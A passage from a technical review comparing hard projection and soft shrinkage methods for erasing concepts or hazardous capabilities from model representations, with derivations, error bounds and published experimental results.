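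Image-model editing comes closer to capability removal. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) edits the linear layers that carry information from the text prompt into the image. The new weights send each erased concept to a chosen target output and keep the outputs for a list of preserved concepts as close as possible to the originals. If the target outputs were all zero, the new weights would be the old ones multiplied by M, with κ = 1 and sums in place of averages. In practice the targets aren't zero. To erase an artist's style, for example, the method gives the artist's name the output for "art", so it replaces the concept as well as suppressing it.

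*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective with separate weights for erasure and preservation, whose ratio corresponds to κ. It offers a proof that the resulting edit always does some damage to the preserved concepts. But the proof treats some zero singular values as positive, so it overlooks the case where the erased and preserved concepts occupy perpendicular directions and the damage is exactly zero. When the concepts overlap, the conclusion is usually right, because the formula for g_j puts the best fraction below 1 wherever a_j and b_j are both positive, and the retained task then loses something.

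SPEED avoids this damage with a null-space projection, which allows changes only along directions that the preserved concepts don't use. This is a hard restriction based on a_j, so any capability that shares directions with the preserved concepts may survive. The unused directions also run out as the list of preserved concepts grows. The method must then allow changes along directions that some preserved concepts use a little, and the damage returns.

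A well-known soft edit follows from M if the retained data vary equally in every direction. Put Σ_R = ρI, where ρ is that common variance, and write R for Σ_F. Then

M = ρ(ρI + κR)⁻¹ = I − R(R + (ρ/κ)I)⁻¹

This is the negated conceptor, I − R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, with α² = κ/ρ. Jaeger introduced conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014). A conceptor C is the matrix that minimises the average of ‖x − Cx‖² plus α⁻² times the sum of C's squared entries, so it balances reproducing the data against keeping its entries small. Subtracting C from the identity gives a matrix that suppresses the directions present in the data.

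*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) applies soft shrinkage to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Their highest-variance directions mostly encode how common a word is, and an earlier method deleted a fixed number of these directions. The negated conceptor instead keeps a fraction α⁻²/(λ_j + α⁻²) of each component, where λ_j is the component's variance. With α = 2, which Liu and colleagues plot for one set of word vectors, a component with variance 0.25 keeps half its size and one with variance 2.25 keeps a tenth. Unlike ridge, the negated conceptor shrinks high-variance components most, because it uses the variance of the data to be suppressed.

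A developer can conveniently compute the negated conceptor from forget data alone, but doing so can increase the side effects. In the three-direction example, suppose both tasks share a readout with equal weights, so the energies are also the variances. The harmful task uses the first two directions equally, so the negated conceptor shrinks both by the same factor, even though the retained task depends far more on the first. Reducing the capability to 1.26 this way has a side effect of 1.38, compared with 0.41 for the edit that uses both forget and retained-task data.

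### Using retained data to choose a direction

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace much of the damage in image-model editing to directions that erased and retained concepts share. The direction for a cartoon character also carries the general look of cartoons, and the direction for a celebrity carries features common to all faces. Deleting it removes both. Their method, CARE, takes the target's direction t and replaces it with

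d = (Σ_R + γI)⁻¹t

where Σ_R comes from a small set of concepts to keep. The inverse divides each component of t by the retained variance along it, plus γ, so d points away from directions in which the retained concepts vary a lot. A very large γ swamps these differences and leaves d parallel to t. CARE then deletes the component along d, with a gate that limits the edit to inputs resembling the target.

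CARE resembles the best edit for a single target. If the forget set contains only t, then Σ_F = ttᵀ, and M subtracts a multiple of t from each input. The multiple depends on the input's component along Σ_R⁻¹t, which is CARE's direction d apart from the γ term. But CARE subtracts d instead of t, so it leaves much of the structure that t shares with the retained concepts.

Upman and colleagues compared CARE with AdaVD, which deletes along t itself, on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They measured damage to the concepts they wanted to keep with FID, a distance between sets of images. When they erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD, and for dogs it was 1.95 with CARE and 2.32 with AdaVD. The score for how well Snoopy images matched the prompt was also slightly lower with CARE, at 19.42 against 20.28, so the better preservation didn't come from weaker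 erasure.

The result was less favourable when Snoopy and Mickey were erased together. CARE again did less damage to the other concepts, but Mickey's score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 in the unedited model. These experiments support the idea that retained energy along the deleted direction causes side effects. They don't compare hard with soft removal, since both methods subtract the component along one chosen direction and apply the same gate.

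### Where estimation variance returns

The derivation treats Σ_F as known, but a developer has to estimate it from a finite forget set. A different sample of hazardous documents would give a different matrix, and so a different edit. If M̂ is the edit computed from a random forget sample and M̄ is its average over such samples, then for a frozen readout

average side effect = side effect of M̄ + variance of the output caused by differences between M̂ and M̄

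This is an ordinary bias-variance decomposition. The variance comes from uncertainty about which directions to remove, whereas in regression it came from uncertainty about the readout's coefficients. The variance of each kind of edit depends on how sensitive that edit is to errors in the estimated matrix.

Hard projection can be very sensitive. Suppose the developer deletes the leading eigenvectors of the estimated matrix, and let E be the difference between that matrix and the true one. Let δ be the eigengap, the distance between the eigenvalues of the deleted directions and those of the rest. The Davis-Kahan theorem, as Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, state it, limits the error in the projection to

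π‖E‖/(2δ)

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. The eigengap in this version compares the true eigenvalues of the deleted directions with the estimated eigenvalues of the others. To guarantee an error below 0.01, it has to be about 157 times ‖E‖. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to the strength of a signal and ‖E‖ to noise.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the gap between the true eigenvalues. For a single eigenvector, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is at most 2‖E‖ divided by that gap. In one of their examples, the important directions have an eigenvalue of 3 and the others have 1. An error slightly larger than 1 then makes every estimated direction perpendicular to the true ones, so a developer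 who deleted the estimated directions would remove none of the important ones.

The negated conceptor has a bound without an eigengap. Write it as α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, and let R̂ = R + E be the estimate of R. Tran and Vu's proof uses a standard identity for the difference between two inverses, which gives

change in the edit = −α⁻²(R̂ + α⁻²I)⁻¹E(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Neither R nor R̂ has negative eigenvalues, so neither inverse can stretch a vector by more than a factor of α². The change is therefore at most α⁻² × α² × ‖E‖ × α² = α²‖E‖.

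In a two-dimensional example, the true variances along two directions are 1.1 and 0.9, and the estimate contains a spurious covariance of 0.1 between them. This error rotates the leading eigenvector by 22.5 degrees and changes the projection that deletes it by 0.38, but it changes the negated conceptor with α = 1 by only 0.026. The negated conceptor keeps about half of each component with or without the error, whereas hard projection deletes one direction and keeps the other, even though the forget data vary almost equally along both.

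The comparison is less clear for strong removal. To leave a tenth of a component with variance λ, the developer must set α² = 9/λ, which makes the conceptor's bound 9‖E‖/λ. If the forget data hardly vary in any other direction, the eigengap is close to λ and the bound for hard projection is only about 1.6‖E‖/λ. The conceptor's bound is pessimistic here, because the error in the edit reaches it only if the estimation error falls in directions in which the forget data barely vary. Soft removal has a clear advantage when the eigenvalues lie close together, and perhaps none when a few forget directions have much more variance than the rest.

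Hard projection can also do better than the Davis-Kahan bound. Tran and Vu prove that, if the eigengap is at least four times ‖E‖, much of the error in the projection can depend on the size of the eigenvalues instead of the gap between them. The improvement is large when E is random and unrelated to the leading eigenvectors. The error in an estimated covariance matrix doesn't fully meet this condition, because it tends to be largest along the high-variance directions.

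All these bounds concern the edit itself. A badly estimated direction causes little damage if the retained tasks hardly use the directions that the edit removes by mistake.

### Limits of the derivation

Unlike a frozen linear readout, a language model's later layers may tolerate small changes in a representation and then fail abruptly. Gandikota and colleagues saw something like this when they erased growing numbers of artists' styles from an image generator. As the number of erased artists rose from one to 100, the score for how well images matched their prompts fell only slightly, from 31.35 to 30.08, although the individual images changed more and more. At 500 artists, the score fell to 21.06 and image quality collapsed. The number of explicitly preserved artists also fell from 900 to 500 between the 100-artist and 500-artist tests, so weaker protection may explain part of the drop.

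Later layers can also counteract an edit. Many language models rescale each representation to a standard size before the next computation, which largely undoes a soft edit that shrinks every direction by the same factor. The model may also hold the same information in other directions or recompute it in a later layer.

The energy left after an edit doesn't reliably measure how much of the dangerous capability remains. On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the answer with the highest score. Shrinking the differences between the scores to a tenth of their size leaves only 1% of the energy but doesn't change which answer comes first. By the formula, the capability is nearly gone, but accuracy is unchanged. Conversely, a modest reduction in energy might be enough to stop an attack that needs many correct steps in a row, because a few errors would make it fail. A developer could then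 choose a soft edit with fewer side effects.

The measured overlap also depends on which directions the developer measures along. Suppose a retained task computes x₁ + x₂ and a harmful one computes x₁ − x₂. Both tasks use both components, so scaling x₁ and x₂ separately can't reduce the harmful output without also changing the retained one. But deleting the direction (1, −1) sets the harmful output to zero and leaves the retained output unchanged. If x₁ varies more than x₂, a refitted readout could still recover part of the harmful output, because x₁ + x₂ is then correlated with x₁ − x₂.

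### Predictions

The derivation leads to four predictions about real models.

1. Damage to a retained task increases with the energy that the task has along the removed directions. The number of directions removed should matter much less, and so should their total variance.
2. At the same level of surviving capability, soft shrinkage does less damage than hard projection if the harmful and retained tasks share directions, and about the same damage if their directions are separate. The advantage should narrow as removal approaches completion.
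3. Soft shrinkage leaves a weakened signal that a later rescaling or further training can recover. Hard projection leaves nothing to recover in the deleted directions, although the capability may survive elsewhere in the model.
4. When the forget set is small and its eigenvalues lie close together, soft edits vary less from one forget sample to another than hard edits do. With a few forget directions that stand out clearly, this difference should shrink or disappear.

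## The cost of complete erasure: theorems and tests from concept erasure

Concept erasure removes one labelled property, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a model's representations. Researchers use it mainly to make classifiers fairer and to find out which properties a model relies on. The usual standard is that no linear classifier should be able to recover the property after the edit.

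Soft shrinkage can't meet this standard, because a classifier can divide each component by its retained fraction and recover the original representation. Complete erasure needs a projection, which raises the question of how much performance on a retained task has to drop.

### When no linear classifier can read a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept label z from a representation x better than a constant prediction if and only if every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z. For a yes-or-no label, this means that inputs with the property and inputs without it have the same mean representation.

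The proof uses the convexity of the standard training losses. The average of a convex loss over a group of inputs is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group depends only on the group's mean representation. If all the groups have the same mean, they have the same average prediction, and a constant predictor would do at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, tilting the constant prediction along the difference between them lowers the usual cross-entropy loss.

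The guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear classifiers. For example, if one group forms a tight cluster and the other forms a ring around it with the same mean, a non-linear classifier could easily separate them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also point out that the guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the edit.

### Why the smallest edit is oblique

Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of x and the label. A linear edit satisfies the condition if it sends c to zero. An earlier method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), does this with an orthogonal projection, which deletes the component of x along c and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

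The condition only determines which direction the edit must delete. It doesn't determine where the points land, and LEACE uses this freedom to move them as little as possible. It whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, then deletes the concept direction and undoes the whitening. For one label and data with mean zero, LEACE subtracts

c × (cᵀΣ⁻¹x)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

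from x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. The soft edit M approaches this formula as κ goes to infinity, if the retain data have covariance Σ and the forget data consist of c alone.

Belrose and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The first coordinate x₁ and the label z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ covaries with the label, so c points along the second axis. The orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ that is independent of the label, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1. Both edits remove all information about z. LEACE's projection is called oblique because it moves each point along c onto a line that isn't perpendicular to c.

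Now suppose a retained task has a frozen readout that outputs x₂. The orthogonal projection wipes out this output, for a side effect of 2, while LEACE's side effect is 1. The proof by Belrose and colleagues covers every way of weighting the directions, so among linear edits that meet the guarantee, LEACE has the smallest side effect for every frozen linear readout at once. Its size follows from the formula above, in a calculation that is original here:

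side effect ÷ variance of the output = squared correlation between the output and the best linear estimate of the concept

In the example, the output x₂ has a correlation of about 0.71 with the label, so the side effect is half of its variance. A correlation of 0.3 would give 9%, and one of 0.9 would give 81%.

PCR has no such freedom, because the components it drops are uncorrelated with the ones it keeps, so the remaining components cannot replace them. A concept direction usually correlates with the rest of the representation. When it does, the energy that a retained task has along the deleted direction overstates the necessary damage, here by a factor of two.

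### Tests on language models

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to remove linear information about parts of speech. They compared it with SAL and with deleting the same number of random directions. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
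| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The number of deleted directions was the same in the last three columns, so it can't explain the differences between them. This supports the prediction that damage depends on how much the retained task uses the deleted directions. Some of LEACE's damage is surely unavoidable, since a model needs to distinguish nouns from verbs to predict text. The extra damage from SAL probably comes from losing other useful features, although part of it may come from SAL's lack of LEACE's correction for the mean. With SAL, LLaMA 7B did worse than the 2.90 scored by a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

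Unlike an orthogonal projection, the oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which is a drawback in deep models. In early experiments, the activations at some layers grew until the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would have increased.

### When the concept is correlated with a retained task

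LEACE does not use labels from any retained task. *SPLICE*, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label unchanged. Among the projections that remove the concept and meet this requirement, it picks the one that moves the points least. No such projection exists if the concept and the task covary with the representation in exactly the same direction.

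For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the concept is x₂, and the retained task's target is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. LEACE sets x₂ to zero, which lowers the covariance between a frozen readout's output and the target from 1 to 0.36. SPLICE replaces x₂ with 4x₁/3, which has the same covariance with the target as x₂, so the output's covariance with the target stays at 1.

But the output is now about 1.67x₁, and its mean squared error is 1.78, compared with 0.64 for LEACE. SPLICE therefore keeps the strength of the task signal but makes larger errors in individual outputs. That may be a good tradeoff for a classifier, where outputs only have to fall on the right side of a boundary, but it's a bad one if the exact values matter.

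The difference disappears if the developer refits the last layer without regularisation. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that projections which delete the same directions then give identical predictions. If P and P′ are two such projections, x and P′x differ only by something that P deletes, so applying P to P′x gives Px. Each edited representation can therefore be computed from the other, so any linear readout of one has an equivalent readout of the other. In the example, both edits leave only multiples of x₁, and the refitted readout is 0.6x₁ for both.

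The choice matters again when the refit includes a ridge penalty, because the penalty discourages the large weights needed to read a signal stored in small coordinates. In the paper's experiments, SPLICE's accuracy advantage disappeared as the regularisation was reduced. The paper also reports failures when SPLICE edits several layers.

Belrose and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, to measure the effect of refitting. Erasing gender from the representations of BERT, an older language model, lowered accuracy at predicting the profession from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%. Refitting also restored much of the bias. Erasure had reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting raised it to 0.158.

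No choice of projection can avoid all of the conflict between a concept and a correlated task. He et al. study chest X-rays, where the task to retain is detecting a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for the condition. Suppose an edit gives patients with the same diagnosis the same mean representation with or without a tube. Patients with tubes have collapsed lungs more often, so their overall mean is closer to the collapsed-lung mean. The overall means with and without a tube can be equal only if the two diagnosis means are also equal, and then no linear signal for the diagnosis remains.

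LEACE equalizes the overall mean representations of X-rays with and without tubes, which removes some of the diagnostic signal and still leaves tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues remove only the information about tubes that the representation carries beyond what the diagnosis already provides. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was no more than a preset margin from LEACE's.

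They also derived an approximate formula for the loss LEACE causes, based on statistics of the unedited data, and its predictions tracked the measured losses across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. This is the closest thing in this literature to a direct test of whether regression-style quantities predict side effects, but it covers only a linear task and a single erased label.

### Limits on any method

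A stronger standard requires hiding the concept from every classifier, linear or not. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive how much information can remain after such erasure. They measure information in bits and assume that representations come from a finite set and each occurs with only one value of the concept.

Under these assumptions, perfect erasure can always keep some information if there are more possible representations than concept values. The edited representation can then contain at most H(x|z) bits about the original representation x, where H(x|z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once the concept z is known.

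Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for each value of a yes-or-no concept. The original representation holds 2 bits, and the most that perfect erasure can keep is H(x|z), which is 1 bit. An edit can reach this limit by merging the first representation of each group into one point and the second of each group into another. The merged point reveals whether the input was first or second in its group, but not which group it came from. Merging can reach the limit only if both groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Otherwise, perfect erasure has to discard more information.

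The relaxed problem is to find the least leakage possible when the edit must keep at least u bits. This minimum is at least max(0, u − H(x|z)) and at most u × I(x;z)/H(x), where I(x;z) is the information about the concept in the original representation and H(x) is the representation's total information. In the example, an edit that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits, and some such edit leaks no more than 0.75. Once u exceeds H(x|z), the limit for perfect erasure, each further bit kept raises the lower bound by one bit. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues build edits only for perfect erasure, so it is still unknown how close a practical method can get to the relaxed limits.

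These bounds treat every bit as equally useful, but a developer cares about particular tasks. Suppose half the inputs have the concept, and the right answer to a question the model should still handle is "yes" for 90% of those inputs and 10% of the others. If the edited representation contains nothing about the concept, any classifier that uses it must answer "yes" equally often in both groups. If it answers "yes" half the time, it is wrong on at least 40% of each group, and no other rate allows a lower average error, so accuracy can't exceed 60%. If the right answer were "yes" for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the limit would be 90%.

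### Gradual and sudden losses

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) varies the number of directions that a projection removes. Its method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of representations, not just the mean, the same for each concept value. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

On Bias in Bios, a newly trained non-linear classifier predicted the profession with 79.5% accuracy from all 768 dimensions of BERT's representation. Accuracy fell to 72.7% with 350 dimensions left, 70.1% with 250, 65.5% with 150 and 54.1% with 50. Removing the first 418 dimensions lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, less than the 11.4 points lost when the last 100 were removed.

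Removing those last hundred dimensions erased little more information about gender. Accuracy at predicting gender had already dropped from 99.4% to 55.9% with 150 dimensions left, and it fell only to 54.1% with 50 left, compared with 53.5% for guessing. In the previous section's derivation, too, the last part of the removal has the largest side effects.

A second dataset shows why the number of dimensions is a poor guide to damage. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased the dialect of tweets, used as a proxy for race, and kept only 15 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, but sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. Race and sentiment aren't associated in this balanced dataset, and fine-tuning the model to recognise sentiment had probably concentrated the relevant information in a few directions.

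Newer methods suggest that much of the loss on Bias in Bios came from the erasure method used, not from erasing gender itself. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept and still preserve everything else.

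Their method kept about 74% accuracy on professions when gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance. LEOPARD kept 65.5% at similar leakage. In their comparison, Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti's *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), kept about 56%, or 61% in a version that uses the profession labels to decide what to preserve. The encoder produces a representation in new coordinates, which the original model's later layers can't use, so these figures apply only to newly trained classifiers.

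Simai and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment that varies the overlap directly. The content to preserve consists of three independent, normally distributed numbers. The concept has four values, the quartiles of a score. The score's correlation r with the first number can be set anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other two numbers are unrelated to the concept.

Leakage stayed near the chance level of 25% at every r, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. Recovery of the first number worsened gradually as r rose, but remained mostly intact up to r = 0.5.

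Some of this loss is unavoidable. The average of the first number differs between the four quartiles, and these differences account for 0.86r² of its variance. A representation that is independent of the concept can't explain that part, so it can explain at most 1 − 0.86r² of the variance. This limit is 95% at r = 0.25, 78% at r = 0.5 and 14% at r = 1. The formula for LEACE's side effect also contains a squared correlation, so the side effect is likewise small when the overlap is weak and grows faster as the overlap increases.

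### From one label to a whole capability

Gender and part of speech are labels with one value per input, which a classifier can check, but the ability to answer expert questions about pathogens isn't a label. A developer could erase all linear signal for the label "this text is about virology", and the model might still answer virology questions correctly. To remove the ability, the developer would have to erase whatever the model uses to get from each question to its answer, which no dataset labels.

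Erasing a field of science could also remove too many directions. Linearly erasing a label with k values removes at most k − 1 directions, so 17 are enough for 18 parts of speech. But a field of science involves thousands of distinctions. If each needed its own direction, complete erasure could remove all of the several thousand dimensions in a typical representation and leave nothing for other tasks. Related distinctions probably share many directions, which would reduce the total, but experiments on gender can't show by how much.

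The tests also measure success differently, by training a new classifier on the edited representation and checking whether it can find the concept. This is closer to what an attacker does by retraining the model than to what a user does by asking it questions. That user might be unable to use a capability long before every trace of it is gone. However, a language model's later layers are non-linear, so they may still be able to use information that LEACE has hidden from every linear classifier.

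The results on correlated tasks carry over more easily because they depend on the geometry of the representation, not on what the label means. If benign and hazardous biology vary together in the model's activations, complete linear removal of one must damage a frozen readout of the other. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech that also check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A single dangerous laboratory technique would be a more informative target than gender, because the developer could compare the loss on that technique with the loss on harmless methods that share its steps.

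## Experiments that compare hard and soft removal directly

If retained tasks share directions with the unwanted capability, the derivation predicts that soft shrinkage does less damage than hard projection when both leave the same amount of that capability. A fair test would apply both edits to the same directions, adjust them until equally little of the capability remained, and then measure the damage. Published comparisons rarely do this. Most fix the strength of each edit in advance, so one edit may do less damage only because it removed less of the capability.

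### Word frequency in word vectors

Liu and colleagues compared their negated conceptor, with α = 2, against all-but-the-top, an earlier hard method that deletes the leading components, which mostly encode word frequency. They tested both methods on Word2Vec and GloVe word vectors. All-but-the-top deletes three components from Word2Vec and two from GloVe.

The main tests check whether words that people judge to be similar also have vectors that point in similar directions. The table gives some of the correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

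| Test | Vectors | Unedited | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex | GloVe | 40.8 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| SimLex | Word2Vec | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
| SimVerb | GloVe | 28.3 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| MTurk | GloVe | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| MTurk | Word2Vec | 68.2 | 69.4 | 66.8 |

Soft shrinkage scored higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons of word similarity and in 8 of the 10 comparisons of sentence similarity, but some of its losses were large. On one set of sentences from the European Parliament, the conceptor lowered Word2Vec's score from 53 to 35, while deletion raised it to 54. The conceptor did better than deletion on the same sentences with GloVe, so the sentences alone don't explain the failure.

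Liu and colleagues also used the edited vectors as the starting point for a neural network that tracks what a user wants from a restaurant-finding system. With Word2Vec, the network identified the type of food correctly 48.6% of the time without an edit, 84.7% after deletion and 78.5% after shrinkage. Average accuracy over food, price and area was nearly equal, at 85.1% after deletion and 85.6% after shrinkage. The two edits gave equivalent results in text classification. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with enough training data can adjust to either edit. This is plausible, because the conceptor is invertible and deletion removed at most 3 of the 300 components.

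We can learn little about side effects from these results, because the removed directions mostly carried unhelpful information. How common a word is has little to do with its meaning, so removing that information usually improved the scores. A developer removing knowledge of hazardous biology expects the scores to fall.

The two edits also differ in strength. All-but-the-top deletes the first two or three components and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the conceptor shrinks every component to some extent. If the next few components also encode word frequency, the conceptor may have done better because it removed more of that information, and deleting a few more components might have worked as well. Liu and colleagues deleted only the recommended number of components and took most of the all-but-the-top scores from an earlier paper, so their results don't show whether it would have.

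### Gender in word vectors and language models

Removing gender bias is a better test because the edit can destroy useful information, such as the gender information a model needs to work out whom "she" refers to.

Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, measured bias with a word association test. One version checks whether career words are closer to male names and family words to female names, and a score of zero means no difference. Unedited GloVe vectors scored 1.78. With directions found from a list of pronouns and other gendered words, deleting the leading component gave 1.81, an older projection designed for gender gave 1.24, and the negated conceptor gave 0.13.

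Other versions of the test gave different results. For mathematics and arts words, with the same vectors and word list, the score was 1.09 before any edit. Deleting the leading component lowered it to 0.89, the gender projection to −0.53, and the conceptor only to 1.04. With the language model BERT, the conceptor raised the career score from 1.21 to 1.31, but lowered it to 0.63 with a longer word list.

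A soft edit can't remove more than deletion does along the same direction, so the conceptor's large advantage on GloVe probably came from also shrinking other directions. The conceptor uses all the variation among the gendered words, and words such as "she", "uncle" and "prince" differ in many ways besides gender. The bias score is also a poor measure of how strong the associations are. It divides an average difference by the spread of the associations, so halving every association would leave the score unchanged.

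Karve and colleagues then checked whether the conceptor had made the vectors worse at representing word meanings. On GloVe, the correlation with human ratings rose from 40.8 to 45.9 on SimLex but fell from 76.0 to 70.9 on an older test, RG65. They didn't report these scores for the hard edits, so their paper compares how much each method removed but not how much damage it did.

Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, reported both for BERT. The bias score in the table comes from a whole-sentence version of the same test, and GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. SentenceDebias projects out a gender subspace. INLP repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender and deletes the direction the classifier uses.

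| Edit to BERT | Type | Remaining bias | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.620 | 77.7 |
| SentenceDebias | Hard | 0.434 | 77.8 |
| INLP | Hard | 0.204 | 76.8 |
| Conceptor | Soft | 0.311 | 79.5 |
| Conceptor at every layer, with further training | Soft | 0.280 | 76.7 |

The conceptor removed more bias than SentenceDebias and had a higher GLUE score. It removed less bias than INLP but had a higher GLUE score, so we can't tell which of those two would do less damage at equal strength. The conceptor with further training had almost the same GLUE score as INLP and left more bias, which slightly favours hard removal. But further training alone lowered BERT's GLUE score by about 0.3 points, so the edit didn't cause all of the loss.

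Yifei and colleagues chose the text source and word lists that gave the conceptor its lowest bias score on BERT, and took the hard methods' results from an earlier benchmark. This selection makes the conceptor look somewhat better. Without it, the conceptor's bias score was mostly between 0.35 and 0.40, still lower than SentenceDebias's score.

The gain of nearly two points on GLUE is harder to interpret. A readout that already predicts as well as possible can't improve when an edit removes part of its input. But researchers normally fine-tune a model on each GLUE task before scoring it, and that training can compensate for lost directions or benefit from the edit. In four other models, from a larger BERT to GPT-J, the conceptor changed the GLUE average by less than 0.2 points.

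### Removing a class from an image classifier

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, used soft shrinkage to make image classifiers forget a whole category, such as cats. They collect activations at each layer for a sample of cats and a sample of everything else, and find the principal directions of each set. If a direction carries a share p of a set's total variance, its importance to that set is

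αp/(αp + 1 − p)

The scaling coefficient α controls how quickly the importance rises with p. At α = 1 the importance equals p, and as α grows the importance approaches 1 for every direction with nonzero variance.

The edit subtracts the part of the forget directions that the retain data don't share. If both sets have the same principal directions, the edit multiplies each component by

1 − f(1 − r)

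where f and r are the direction's importance to the forget and retain sets. With the coefficients that worked best for cats, 3 for the forget set and 100 for the retain set, a direction with 10% of the variance in both sets keeps 98% of its size. If it has only 0.1% of the retain variance, it keeps 77%. The method changes the weights of every convolutional and linear layer, so the effect can build up through the network.

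This rule shrinks a direction less if the retained data use it more, as does the optimal fraction a_j/(a_j + κb_j) from the derivation, though the two formulas differ. A fully hard version would need a threshold. Without one, every direction would count as completely important to both sets, so the method would treat all of them as shared and remove nothing.

Kodge and colleagues removed the cat category from a ten-category classifier, varying the forget and retain coefficients each from 0.3 to 1,000. Raising the forget coefficient lowered accuracy on the other nine categories, and raising the retain coefficient increased it. Accuracy on cats was already zero over much of the range, so more shrinkage did extra damage with no measured benefit, although the model may still have contained information about cats. These tests vary only the amount of shrinkage, so they don't show how a hard projection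 would perform at the same strength.

After the edit, the classifier labelled most cats as dogs, and dogs were the only other category it recognised less often than before. Accuracy on dogs fell much further, by 13.7 points, when the retain sample contained no dogs. Leaving out any other category lowered accuracy on that category by at most 1.7 points. Before the edit, the classifier had mistaken 8% of cats for dogs, but no more than about 3% for any other category.

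Kodge and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, including 118 dog breeds. Removing Tibetan terriers from a vision transformer lowered its average accuracy on the remaining categories by only about one point, but accuracy on the five categories it had most often confused with Tibetan terriers fell from 80.8% to 54.4%. The corresponding drop in VGG11, an older network, was from 63.6% to 14.4%. Damage therefore depends strongly on overlap, as the derivation predicts, even when a soft edit is designed to protect shared directions. Averaging accuracy over many unrelated tasks can hide most of this damage.

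### Choosing the direction softly in image generators

Shrinking all directions equally has little effect on a model's output, as noted earlier, and a small experiment in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Halving the weights that carry the text prompt into an image generator barely changed the model's drawings of cats, while a slight rotation of the same weights clearly changed what it drew. The experiment covered only one concept.

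CARE, the method of Upman and colleagues described earlier, deletes along d = (Σ_R + γI)⁻¹t instead of the target's own direction t. It becomes AdaVD when γ is very large. As γ goes to zero, d approaches the part of t that is perpendicular to the retained vectors, and deleting that part leaves every combination of those vectors unchanged.

For example, suppose t = (1, 1) and the retained concepts have a mean square of 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second. With γ = 10, d points in almost the same direction as t. The second coordinate of d is twice the first with γ = 1 and eleven times the first with γ = 0.1, so at γ = 0.1 the edit leaves the first axis mostly unchanged.

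CARE is therefore soft only in how it chooses a direction. When an input closely matches the target, CARE's gate still allows full deletion of the component along d.

Upman and colleagues tested several values of γ while erasing the actor Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion, and an intermediate value worked better than either extreme. Before any edit, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, was 30.8. With γ at 0.05 or 0.1 it was still 30.0, so the method erased almost nothing. At γ = 0.2 it dropped to 17.2, lower than AdaVD's 19.0 in the same test. Images of Tom Cruise also changed less than with AdaVD, with an FID of 6.5 instead of 11.7.

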